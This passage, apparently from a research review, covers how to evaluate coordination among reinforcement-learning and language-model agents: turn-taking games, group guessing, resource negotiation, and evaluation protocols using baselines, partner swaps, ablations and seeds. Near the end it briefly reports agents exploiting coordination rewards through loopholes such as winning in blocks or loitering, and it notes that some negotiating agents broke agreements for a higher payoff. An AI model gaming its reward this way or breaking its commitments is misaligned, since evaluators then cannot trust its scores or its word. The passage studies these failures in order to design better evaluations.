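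Shuffling doesn't remove this bias, because it also cuts the link between each agent's actions and its own observations. A better baseline would swap an agent's actions only between moments when it had seen nearly the same things. Same-moment coupling needs the same caution, because its true value is zero for feed-forward agents. Those agents still scored 0.01 to 0.02 in the original Overcooked kitchens, at least as high as the recurrent agents.

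The two papers also report conflicting results for a simpler measure, how strongly actions depend on current observations. For independent PPO, the 2025 paper reports 69% of the maximum in Hanabi and 22% on a randomised SMAX map with five units. The 2026 paper reports about 11% for Hanabi and 31% for the SMAX map, which reverses the order. The papers use different maximums, but switching to the 2026 maximum should have raised the Hanabi percentage.

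The memory result does not share these weaknesses. Use of history exceeded its baseline everywhere, so the count of 16 depends only on comparing returns.

Directed influence is also a sounder measure than private information flow, because its formula leaves out the second agent's current observation. If one agent puts an onion in the pot and the other sees it and fetches a plate, the measure should detect this. But a positive value does not prove that one agent influenced the other. If the first agent sees a pot start to boil before its partner does, its history helps predict the partner's next move even if it did nothing. To establish influence, researchers would have to change the first agent's actions and check whether the second agent's behaviour changes.

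In their one intervention, Tessera and colleagues added random noise to the observations of feed-forward agents in two MPE tasks. Returns fell further in Simple Spread than in Simple Reference, where actions depended less on observations. The measure predicts this difference, but with only two tasks, it could have other causes.

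## Groups of language-model agents: guessing games, alternation and negotiation

The agents in StarCraft and Hanabi learned by adjusting their networks over many episodes. An agent built on a large language model usually keeps the same network throughout a game and adapts only through the text it is given. Before each move, a program sends the model the rules, a record of earlier rounds and a request for its next move. The model can respond to its partner's past moves only because they are in that record. The language models in the El Farol, fishing, clinic and coercion experiments worked in much the same way.

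Self-play between copies of a language model differs from self-play in Hanabi, where two agents from one training run have practised together. The copies have not, but their shared habits help them when they should make the same choice and hinder them when they should choose differently.

### GPT-4 and a partner that takes turns

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round, two-player games. They divided each player's points by the most it could have earned had both players acted in its favour every round. GPT-4 had the highest average score in every family of games. It scored 0.87 in the prisoner's dilemma family, which rewards self-interest, and 0.80 in "biased" games, where both players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones.

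One biased game is the Battle of the Sexes, another version of Bach or Stravinsky. If both players choose football, player 1 gets 10 points and player 2 gets 7. If both choose ballet, the payoffs are reversed. Taking turns earns each player 85 points over ten rounds. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) counts this alternation as an equilibrium of the repeated game. A player who breaks it gets nothing in that round.

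Akata and colleagued paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its favourite in all ten rounds, so the two picked the same option in only five. GPT-4 earned 50 points and its partner 35. Changing the option labels, the units of reward or the cover story made no difference.

When asked to predict its partner's next move, GPT-4 was right from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it only observed the game. When prompted to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it alternated from round 5 and matched its partner in eight rounds, which raised the payoffs to 71 and 65. The prompt also improved coordination in games with 195 human players, who scored more in the Battle of the Sexes as a result.

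Judged by payoff alone, GPT-4 would have been the best player in the group. Its failure became clear when it played the alternating partner. Payoff scores even favour domination over turn-taking, because a player scores 1 if its partner always gives way but only 0.85 if the two alternate perfectly. Counting matches can also mislead. When both players used the predict-first prompt, they matched in every round, but always on player 1's favourite. Two copies of the alternating program never matched, because each began with the other's favourite.

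### Do newer models alternate?

Akata and colleagues released their preprint in May 2023, and the models they tested are now several generations old. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models played the Battle of the Sexes against an alternating program, but the published coordination rates, from 0.62 to 0.85, pool six games. These rates measure how often the players' choices matched and don't show whether the players took turns. One of the six games is matching pennies, in which one player wins by failing to match.

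Results for small models show that alternation can mislead researchers who look at each agent separately. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In their Snowdrift game, each player gets 3 points if both choose A and nothing if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 1 point and the other gets 5.

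| Pattern in Snowdrift | How often each agent switches | Average points per agent per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both always choose A | Never | 3 |
| One chooses A and the other B, then they swap | Every round | 3 |
| Both choose A, then both choose B | Every round | 1.5 |
| Both toss coins | Half the time | 2.25 |

In 583 of 600 pairs of Qwen 2.5 7B agents playing without messages, both agents switched options every round. In 88% of those pairs, the two agents chose the same option each time, so they earned less than they would have by tossing coins. Only about 69 of the 600 pairs took turns. Both patterns give the two agents equal totals over ten rounds and have each agent choose A half the time. Payoff would have revealed that the synchronised pairs were doing badly, but only the joint record of choices showed why.

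Lorè and colleagues then let each agent send a one-sentence, non-binding message before every round. Across all models and four games, switching fell from 63.8% to 18.9%. Payoffs rose, mainly because the agents settled on both choosing A. They did not learn to take turns from the messages. The original cycling may have come from a tendency to avoid repeating the last action in the prompt, but the researchers did not test this.

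The cycling may not extend to stronger models. It also appeared in Harmony, where one action is best whatever the partner does. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that models without explicit reasoning often failed to cooperate in that game, while reasoning models cooperated in every round. But Harmony doesn't require turn-taking, and in the Battle of the Sexes, where agents have to settle who gives way, Sinishaw and colleagues found that copies of some models still tended to duplicate each other's choice.

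The negotiation experiment described below measures turn-taking more directly in three models released in 2025 and 2026. The better-paid agent changed between consecutive rounds in 16.3% of cases, and the rate of sustained alternation over four rounds was only 2.2%. These figures include games in which the agents' goals were fully compatible and turn-taking was unnecessary, so a lack of alternation was not always a failure. None of these studies reports how often the strongest 2026 models take turns when doing so would help.

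### Guessing a number as a group

Larger groups can also fail because their members react the same way. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) gives ten agents a task in which each proposes a whole number and the sum must match a hidden target. The agents don't know how many others there are or what the others guessed. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

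If the target is 253, ten agents that always make the same guess will never reach it, because their guesses can only sum to a multiple of ten. Some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs, although nobody has assigned these roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave only the instructions. The persona prompt also gave each agent an invented identity, with a job, personality and values. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Success rates did not differ significantly among the three prompts, so an evaluator who measured only success would conclude that the prompts made no difference.

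Riedl measured synergy to look for differences in how the groups worked. Synergy is information that several agents carry jointly but not individually. For example, if a light comes on when two fair coins match, seeing one coin doesn't help predict whether the light is on, but seeing both is enough to know. Redundancy is the opposite, where each agent carries the same information.

One of the tests compares how well the group as a whole and its separate members predict the group's next error:

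Group-level information = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here I is mutual information, V is the group error (the sum of the guesses minus the target), and Xₖ is agent k's guess minus an equal share of the target. A positive result means that the current group error predicts the next one better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. Because this sum counts redundant information more than once, the result can be negative even when synergy is present. A second test avoids this by separating synergy from redundancy for each pair of agents.

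Riedl compared the results with two kinds of shuffled data. One shuffle broke the link between the guesses and the agents that made them, to test whether stable identities mattered. The other shifted the agents' records in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but disrupted its alignment with the others. Shifting the records is a better control than shuffling each agent's actions at random, because an agent that swings up and down by itself still does so in the shifted data.

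Both tests found synergy under all three prompts, but the evidence comes from pooling many groups. On the first test, only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the 5% significance threshold, which is no more than chance would produce. The pooled result was highly significant and held up under several small-sample corrections. The test may therefore provide evidence about a large collection of groups, but it can't show whether a particular group is coordinating.

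Groups could also show synergy without working towards the target. Under the plain and persona prompts, three agents' guesses together carried almost no information about the group's next error. They carried clearly more when the prompt told agents to think about the others, and agents in those groups also differed more consistently from one another. However, the best pair's guesses carried nearly as much information as all three agents' guesses, so the improvement came mostly from closer alignment between pairs of agents.

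The link between these measures and success was weak. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but the two together did (p = 0.014). The estimated indirect benefit of the third prompt, through greater synergy, fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Games ended as soon as the group succeeded, so successful groups left shorter records, and estimates of synergy and redundancy are more inflated when records are shorter. Riedl corrected for this bias and repeated some analyses using only the first 10 or 15 rounds. He acknowledges, however, that synergy, redundancy and performance develop together and are hard to separate.

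*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) summarises the finding as performance improving only when both synergy and redundancy are present, which is too strong a claim for a statistical association in one task. The information measures showed that groups with similar success rates behaved differently, but not that the difference would matter to someone who only wants the right number.

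Of four other models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. Some agents running Qwen3, a reasoning model, got stuck deliberating endlessly while trying to reconcile their own search with the group's feedback.

### Negotiating over a shared supply

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, studied pairs of agents that could talk, unlike the guessing agents. The two agents buy from a shared supply of resources such as wood and stone, and each has private projects that turn certain combinations into points. Each agent can send up to five messages before both place their orders simultaneously. If their combined order for any resource exceeds the supply, both get nothing for that round. A game lasts four rounds.

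The researchers varied how far the agents' goals conflicted. Their compatibility ratio divides the highest reward two agents can earn together by the sum of what each could earn if it had the supply to itself. At a ratio of 1.0, both agents can earn as much as they would alone. At 0.5, two agents that could each earn 100 alone can earn only 100 between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games, some between two agents running the same model and others between different models.

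Yao and colleagues first checked whether a single agent with full information could find the best joint allocation. They kept only the scenarios that all three models solved in one attempt. Each model could therefore solve every remaining scenario, but it might not do so every time, since some of those single attempts may have been lucky.

They also ran matching pairs without any messages. The table gives averages across the three models.

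| Compatibility | Efficiency without messages | Efficiency with messages | Rounds within supply, without messages | Rounds within supply, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

The pairs in the last row reached the best joint result in only 70.2% of rounds, even though their goals did not conflict and each model had solved the same scenarios alone. Someone who saw only the 87.2% in that row might reasonably call it a success. The comparison without messages shows that the conversations did help.

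The researchers describe four ways in which pairs fell short:

- **Lost history.** When one agent's record was erased after each round, pairs running Qwen or GPT-5 mini reached the best result less often, by 7.7 and 6.3 percentage points. Sonnet pairs did slightly better.
- **Stubborn anchoring.** Pairs often repeated an earlier allocation that stayed within supply but could have been better. They did this in 40.7% of such cases when both kept their records and in 15.9% when one agent's record was erased, so remembering the past could also hold them back.
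- **Perfunctory fairness.** Agents sometimes ordered equal amounts of a resource although their projects had different needs.
- **Broken agreements.** Agents agreed on a division and then ordered something else. The researchers call this a failure of "referential binding", meaning that the model did not connect what it had said to what it then did.

Perfunctory fairness is the failure an equality score would be most likely to reward, but there is little evidence that it did much harm. Agents placed equal orders in 12.5% of rounds, and 48.8% of those rounds fell short of the best result. The published results imply that about 48% of all rounds fell short, so equal orders were about as successful as other orders overall, though they may have been worse in particular kinds of game.

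The cause of the broken agreements is also uncertain. In some transcripts an agent worked out a new order without mentioning its earlier proposal, which fits the researchers' explanation. In others it switched to an order that gave it a higher payoff, which looks more like breaking a promise. Yao and colleagues list separating these causes as future work. A language model labelled the broken agreements, and its labels agreed only moderately with human labels in a sample of 40 rounds.

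### What full information changed

Yao and colleagues tested whether pairs failed only because the agents didn't know each other's projects. They ran 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini in which both agents saw all the projects from the start.

| Measure | Private projects | Projects visible to both |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds over supply | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Rounds with the best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
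| Perfunctory fairness | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Stubborn anchoring | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Broken agreements | 14.8% | 13.8% |

Sharing the information raised payoffs, but the other rows show that it did so mainly by preventing excess orders. The pairs reached the best result no more often than before, broke agreements about as often, and stuck to poor allocations twice as often, so lack of information was only part of the problem.

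Conflicts of interest may explain some of the remaining shortfall. When goals clash, the best joint result can give one agent much more than the other, which gives the disadvantaged agent a reason to resist. Stastny and colleagues' bargaining agents failed in a similar way when they disagreed about what was fair. But conflict can't explain the shortfall where compatibility is 1.0, and there full information lowered the share of best results from 69.4% to 64.4%.

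The researchers say they chose this pair because it was the weakest mixed pair under strong conflict, which would make the test conservative. But in their results, Qwen with Sonnet was weaker, with an Efficiency of 63.8% compared with 74.0% for the chosen pair. More information might have helped Qwen with Sonnet more than it helped the chosen pair.

### When mixed pairs did better

In Hanabi, agents usually scored lower with a partner from another training run. Yao and colleagues found the reverse under strong conflict, where every mixed pair had a higher Efficiency than either of its models achieved with a copy of itself. The last column, calculated from the published figures, excludes rounds in which the pair exceeded the supply and earned nothing.

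| Pair, compatibility 0.5 | Efficiency | Rounds over supply | Rounds with the best joint result | Efficiency when within supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 68.2% | 22.7% | 38.4% | 88% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 63.7% | 30.0% | 27.5% | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 with itself | 56.8% | 38.8% | 32.5% | 93% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 mini | 79.8% | 10.6% | 34.4% | 89% |
| GPT-5 mini with Qwen 3.5 | 74.0% | 16.9% | 31.9% | 89% |
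| Qwen 3.5 with Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% | 29.4% | 21.9% | 90% |

The advantage came from avoiding excess orders. When their orders stayed within the supply limit, all six pairs collected about nine-tenths of the possible reward. Each mixed pair reached the ideal division less often than the better of its two models did when paired with a copy of itself. Yao and colleagues suggest that different habits help when goals conflict. Two copies may insist on the same resource or give way at the same moment, as the small models did in Snowdrift. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

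Qwen with Sonnet led Sonnet with itself by only 0.1 percentage points, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. The other two mixed pairs led by 5.8 and 11.6 points. With less conflict, mixed pairs did not always lead. At a compatibility of 0.8, GPT-5 mini had an Efficiency of 85.6% with a copy of itself, 77.4% with Qwen and 89.7% with Sonnet.

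## How the cases compare, and how to test for coordination

When researchers swapped partners, scores fell in Hanabi but often rose in the resource negotiations, so a test that exposes one kind of coordination failure can miss another. For each case, the table lists the coordination required, the score that looked good, what that score left out and the test that exposed the failure.

| Case | Coordination wanted | Score that looked good | What it left out | Test that exposed the failure |
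|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honey-Jar Game with three learners, Papadopoulos and colleagues | One agent at the jar per episode, in turn | Reward Fairness of 0.92 | Scale, and possibly order | Efficiency of 0.52, against 0.87 for random agents |
| Minority game, Savit and colleagues | An even split in every round | Average attendance | Variance | Comparison with coin-flippers |
| Three language models sharing one unit, Mori and Johnson | One request per round | Total payoff, the same for perfect use and for a two-way overload | Scale (units obtained) | Overload rate |
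| Shared lake, Piatti and colleagues | Catches that let the fish recover | Equality of 1.00 | Scale | Months survived and total catch |
| Apple harvesting, Perolat and colleagues | Steady harvesting without force | Total reward, which recovered fully | Pressure | Number of agents in time-out |
| Foraging with a Tyrant, *Can Standard MARL Metrics Distinguish Communicative from Strategic Action?* | Access without threats | Group reward | Pressure | Coercion index |
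| Hanabi, Hu and colleagues | A convention that separately trained agents share | Self-play score of 23.97 out of 25 | Partners | Cross-play score of 2.52 |
| StarCraft battles, Ellis and colleagues | Tactics that respond to the battlefield | Share of battles won | Use of information | Agents that could not see the battlefield |
| Battle of the Sexes, Akata and colleagues | Taking turns | GPT-4's average payoff, the highest of five models | Order | A partner that alternates |

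### Where a baseline was enough

In several cases, comparing an ordinary score with the right baseline would have exposed the failure without a new kind of measure. The Honey-Jar learners scored below random agents on efficiency. In the lake, the Llama-2-70B agents caught 20 tons each when 120 were available. Players in a swinging minority game earn less than coin-flippers, as did the synchronised Qwen agents that Lorè and colleagues tested in Snowdrift.

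Baselines don't help when good and bad behaviour earn the same reward. Three agents that take turns using one unit get the same totals as three that take turns staying out of an overload. The four Hanabi training methods scored nearly the same in self-play but very differently in cross-play. On several StarCraft maps, agents that could not see the battle won as often as agents that could. A Tyrant that dictates where the others forage but leaves the shares equal would pass any check on totals.

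Bad ordering belongs with these harder cases because reordering episodes cannot change a total. The experimental evidence for it is weaker than this mathematical argument, though. The clearest example is Hawkins and Goldstone's human pairs, which had similar scores but differed in stability. The published Honey-Jar results don't show how much of the coordination failure in that game came from ordering.

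### An evaluation procedure

The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most work. The first three mostly need a record of what each agent did and earned, plus simple baseline runs. Steps 4 and 5 need new episodes and sometimes new training, and the last two concern repetition and reporting.

1. State the joint pattern wanted before looking at the results. Otherwise an evaluator can call whatever the agents did "coordination". Cardei and colleagues start from the moments when the agents' choices depend on one another, and count failures per such moment so that long or busy episodes don't look worse than short ones. They also warn that a low rate of interference may only mean that the agents are inactive. The pattern should require more than one agent. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) reports that outcome scores for teams of language models largely tracked what the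 lead agent covered, and recommends criteria that the lead cannot satisfy from its own files.

2. Compare the group with random, scripted and best-possible play. Random play gives the score available without learning, a script gives the score of a simple rule, and the best possible result shows how much room is left. *FM-Bench* (2026), in which language models manage competing sports clubs, uses all three and adds an idle script that does nothing. Random play ranks below the idle script there, so a model could beat random play and still do worse than one that does nothing. In *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a combat benchmark, every learning method still lost to the scripted opponents after 40 million game steps. After longer training, the best method won 579 of 600 games against them. Evaluators should also report how their random agents behave, since the Honey-Jar baseline depends on how often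 they move.

3. Report each agent's results over short windows as well as its total. Totals cannot show a long wait, and an average across agents can hide one that never gets a turn. The window should match the longest wait the task can tolerate, as it does in wireless networks.

4. Swap partners. A group that works only with its training partners may fail after a single replacement. The swaps should cover every role, because *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* found that changing the lead agent moved the score considerably, while changing its specialist partners produced about as many gains as losses. Some replacements should behave badly. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for games that mix cooperation and competition, tests how a policy reacts when partners change how much they cooperate, and keeps the results separate from the reward ranking. Its reason is that two algorithms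 with indistinguishable rewards may respond very differently to exploitation or to a partner's failure. Where one agent can punish the others, the evaluator should also run the group without that power.

5. Remove observations, memory or messages, one at a time. If nothing changes, the score is no evidence that the agents use them. Tessera and colleagues found a significant benefit from memory in only 16 of 37 scenarios. Removing messages can have opposite effects in different tasks. In the clinic that Paliskara and colleagues simulated, teams did better without messages, but in two of their other settings the silent teams collapsed. Agents that have never experienced the restriction may fail simply because the input is unfamiliar, so the fairest comparison retrains them without the missing part.

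6. Repeat the whole test with new training runs and in different settings. One trained group may be lucky, and a score that works in one setting may fail in another. In Mori and Johnson's game, total payoff reveals overload with four agents and two units but not with three agents and one.

7. Report the scores side by side instead of combining them into one index. Papadopoulos and colleagues recommend this because Efficiency and Reward Fairness describe how much the agents gain and how evenly, while the alternation scores describe when.

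A drop in score at step 5 still needs an explanation. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited a benchmark in which a team of agents defends a simulated computer network. The simulator ignores any order to an agent that is still busy, but it deducts a point for each ignored order to restore a machine. When the researchers stopped one trained team from checking which agents were busy, its score fell by 146 points per episode, although it carried out exactly the same actions. The entire loss came from these deductions. Judged by score alone, the team would have seemed to be defending the network less well.

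Measures of behaviour can mislead in the same way if reported alone. In Cardei and colleagues' task-allocation testbed, a conflict is a task that more than one agent picks at once. Suppose there are six agents. If three pick task 1 and three pick task 2, there are two conflicts and four idle agents. If two pick task 1, two pick task 2 and the other two pick tasks 3 and 4, there are still two conflicts but only two idle agents. The researchers therefore report conflicts, idle agents, the number of different tasks taken and the completion rate together.

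### Three robots and one charger

Suppose three robots share a charger over 12 slots and use it in the order AAAABBBBCCCC. The charger is always in use and each robot gets four slots, so the efficiency and fairness scores are both 1.

Whether this is good coordination depends on the batteries. If a robot can go only four slots without charging, A and C both run flat, because C waits eight slots before its first charge and A waits eight after its last. If the batteries last all day, the same order may be best, since each robot travels to the charger only once.

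A simple measure of the bunching is how often the same robot holds two slots in a row. Of the 11 neighbouring pairs of slots, 9 repeat a robot, three within each block. The baseline is a random shuffle of the 12 slots in which each robot still gets four. Whichever robot holds a given slot also holds 3 of the other 11, so any neighbouring pair repeats with probability 3/11. The shuffle therefore averages 11 × 3/11 = 3 repeats, while a rotation has none.

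| Order | Efficiency | Fairness | Repeats in 11 pairs | Three-slot windows that include all three robots | CALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAABBBBCCCC | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 of 10 | 0.24 |
| Shuffled, on average | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.9 of 10 | 0.59 |
| ABCABCABCABC | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 1.00 |

Only 6 of the 34,650 possible orders have nine repeats, so a random shuffle would produce this much bunching about once in 5,800 tries. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the calculation doesn't test whether the bunching is harmful.

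An order can avoid repeats without being a rotation. In ABABACBCACBC, no robot charges twice in a row, but C waits five slots for its first turn, whereas no robot in a rotation waits more than two. Of the 1,092 orders without repeats, only six are perfect rotations. A report should therefore give each robot's longest wait as well as the number of repeats.

Combining the scores into one index would hide the problem again. The block order averages 0.75 across Efficiency, fairness and CALT. A group that scored 0.75 on all three would get the same index, although it would waste a quarter of the charging time and share the rest unevenly.

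The remaining steps require the robots themselves. If they do rotate, the evaluator could replace B with a robot from another training run and, in a separate test, hide the display that shows who charged last. If the rotation breaks down only when B is replaced, it probably depends on a private convention. If it breaks down only when the display is hidden, the robots were using it to take turns, and it has to be reliable wherever they work.

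### Seeds, intervals and tuning

A random seed fixes the chance events in a training run, including the agents' starting values and exploration. Different seeds can lead the same algorithm to different joint patterns. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 75 papers and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Published results for QMIX, the most popular algorithm in the survey, differed widely on the same StarCraft map, even between papers that used the same game version and training time.

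Gorsane and colleagues proposed a standard protocol:

- 10 independent training runs
- 32 test episodes at each checkpoint, and 320 for the best policy found
- 95% confidence intervals
- the same computing budget for tuning every method

Tessera and colleagues' 2026 study of memory follows much of this protocol, including the 10 runs and 32 test episodes. It summarises results with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs so that a few extreme ones don't dominate.

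The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". For several seeds it gives a simple 95% interval:

mean ± t × s / √n

Here n is the number of training runs, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t is a multiplier that grows as n shrinks. The interval extends 9 standard deviations to each side of the mean with two runs, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. The book adds that scores in this field are often skewed, and that resampling the runs is then a safer way to estimate the interval.

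The Honey-Jar results average two runs. By this formula, the interval around the ten-agent Efficiency of 0.409 excludes the random score of 0.443 only if the two runs differ by no more than about 0.005. For three agents, the gap between 0.517 and 0.866 is large enough that the runs could differ by 0.05 and the interval would still exclude the random score.

Recent studies of other learning problems found similar limits. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained each method 20 times on eight tasks. The interval extended about 90% of the mean to each side with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first few runs happened to agree, so a narrow interval from three runs may be luck.

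Small samples can also miss real differences. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) estimated that, in a noisy environment, its statistical test would detect a 1.5-fold difference between two methods' worst-case results 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. A non-significant result from five seeds is therefore weak evidence that two groups coordinate equally well. Small samples can make a useless change look beneficial, too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a finding that this happens about half the time when researchers compare average scores, without intervals, from five runs per task on a set of Atari games.

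Testing one trained group for more episodes doesn't solve this problem. The released version of KEEP, one of the network defenders that Rice and colleagues audited, scored −191, with an interval about 23 points wide. When they retrained it from scratch three times with repaired training code, the average scores ranged from −317 to −190. The released version's interval reflects only variation between test episodes, not variation between training runs. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) accounts for both by resampling the training seeds and then the test episodes within each seed, though with only three seeds its intervals are still approximate.

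Chance during play can affect scores by itself. The benchmark's evaluation script fixed the random seed for the simulated network but not for the agents' choices, so two identical policies could score as much as 14.9 points apart on the same set of networks. The top two entries on the leaderboard were only 4.65 points apart.

Evaluators can sometimes compare two systems more precisely with the same number of runs by giving both the same seeds and comparing them seed by seed. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this in a simulated economy of 100 households, with and without a basic income. Over 44 runs, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 when the runs were paired and −0.097 to 0.018 when they were treated as independent, so only the paired interval excluded zero. If the two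 systems vary equally and their results have a correlation of ρ across seeds, pairing gives the same precision as 1/(1 − ρ) times as many independent runs, or ten times as many at a correlation of 0.9. If the correlation is negative, pairing makes the estimate less precise. Evaluators should therefore check the correlation, especially when comparing very different agents, such as learners and scripts.

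Tuning can reverse a ranking even when the algorithms stay the same. In one *CRAX* task, three methods earned rewards between 25 and 34. Lowering a single setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised their rewards to about 81 and moved them ahead of a method that had outscored them. The Honey-Jar results come from a single set of learning settings, so they don't show how well Q-learning would do with tuning.

### Selective reporting

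One objection to this procedure is that it gives researchers more numbers to choose from. If they compare ten independent measures and no real difference exists, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% significance test. They could then report only that one.

The danger is real, but relying on one payoff score doesn't remove it. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original StarCraft data, in which QMIX outperformed an algorithm called VDN across 14 maps. When they used only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a typical selection in published work, the two algorithms performed equally well and VDN learned faster. There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, so a researcher with a single metric still has many chances to find a favourable result.

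*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by that number, so with ten tests, a 5% threshold becomes 0.5% for each. This makes real differences harder to detect, so experiments need more seeds. The correction is also stricter than necessary when the measures overlap, as measures of coordination usually do. An easier safeguard is to name one main measure in advance, based on the pattern stated in step 1, and label the others as exploratory. Publishing the full record of actions and rewards also lets other researchers calculate measures that the paper omits.

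Rice and colleagues examined five published tables comparing network defenders. None included all four details readers need to compare the numbers: the version of the trained agents, how their random choices were drawn, what counted as a correct repair, and which attacker the agents faced.

### The cost of swapping partners

Testing every pair of agents soon takes a lot of compute, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Ten separately trained agents form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. The number of combinations grows even faster for larger teams. If each of four places can go to an agent from any of five training runs, there are 625 possible teams.

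Testing every pairing is often practical in fast simulators. The final tournament in *MARL-BattleGrounds* had 200 games for each of the 36 pairings of nine policies, and all 7,200 games took 8.2 minutes on one graphics card. The policies were opponents, but pairing them as partners should take about as long. At that speed, 90 policies would need about 15 hours. Training the separate agents usually takes far more computation than playing them against one another, and tests with people or large language models cost more per game.

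When there are too many pairings to test, an evaluator can replace one agent at a time, which takes one test per position in the team. This would catch a team that fails whenever any member changes, but could miss two newcomers that fail only when paired with each other. Testing a random sample of mixed teams can cover some of those cases. A team needs fewer swaps if its owner always trains and replaces it as a unit.

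### Metrics as training rewards

When a coordination measure exposes a failure, researchers can reward agents for improving their scores on it. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest this for their own measures in *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*, but warn that a measure used in training is no longer an independent check. Agents that learn to maximise it will score well whether or not they coordinate as the researchers intended.

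Agents trained on Rotational Periodicity could earn the full reward if A won 500 times and then B won 500 times, without learning to take turns. When Aloor and colleagues rewarded equal distances, agents exploited a similar loophole by loitering.

Researchers can still use such rewards. But when they penalise conflicts over tasks, as Cardei and colleagues did, a fall in conflicts shows only that the penalty worked. To find out whether the agents coordinate better, an evaluator has to measure something the reward didn't include, such as idle time or the rate at which agents finish tasks.

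The replacement should also be a different kind of measure from the one used in training. CALT and EALT both reward a variety of arrivals within the same short windows, so an agent trained on one would probably improve on the other even if it had found a loophole. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest inspecting the sequence of wins, which would immediately show the two blocks of 500.
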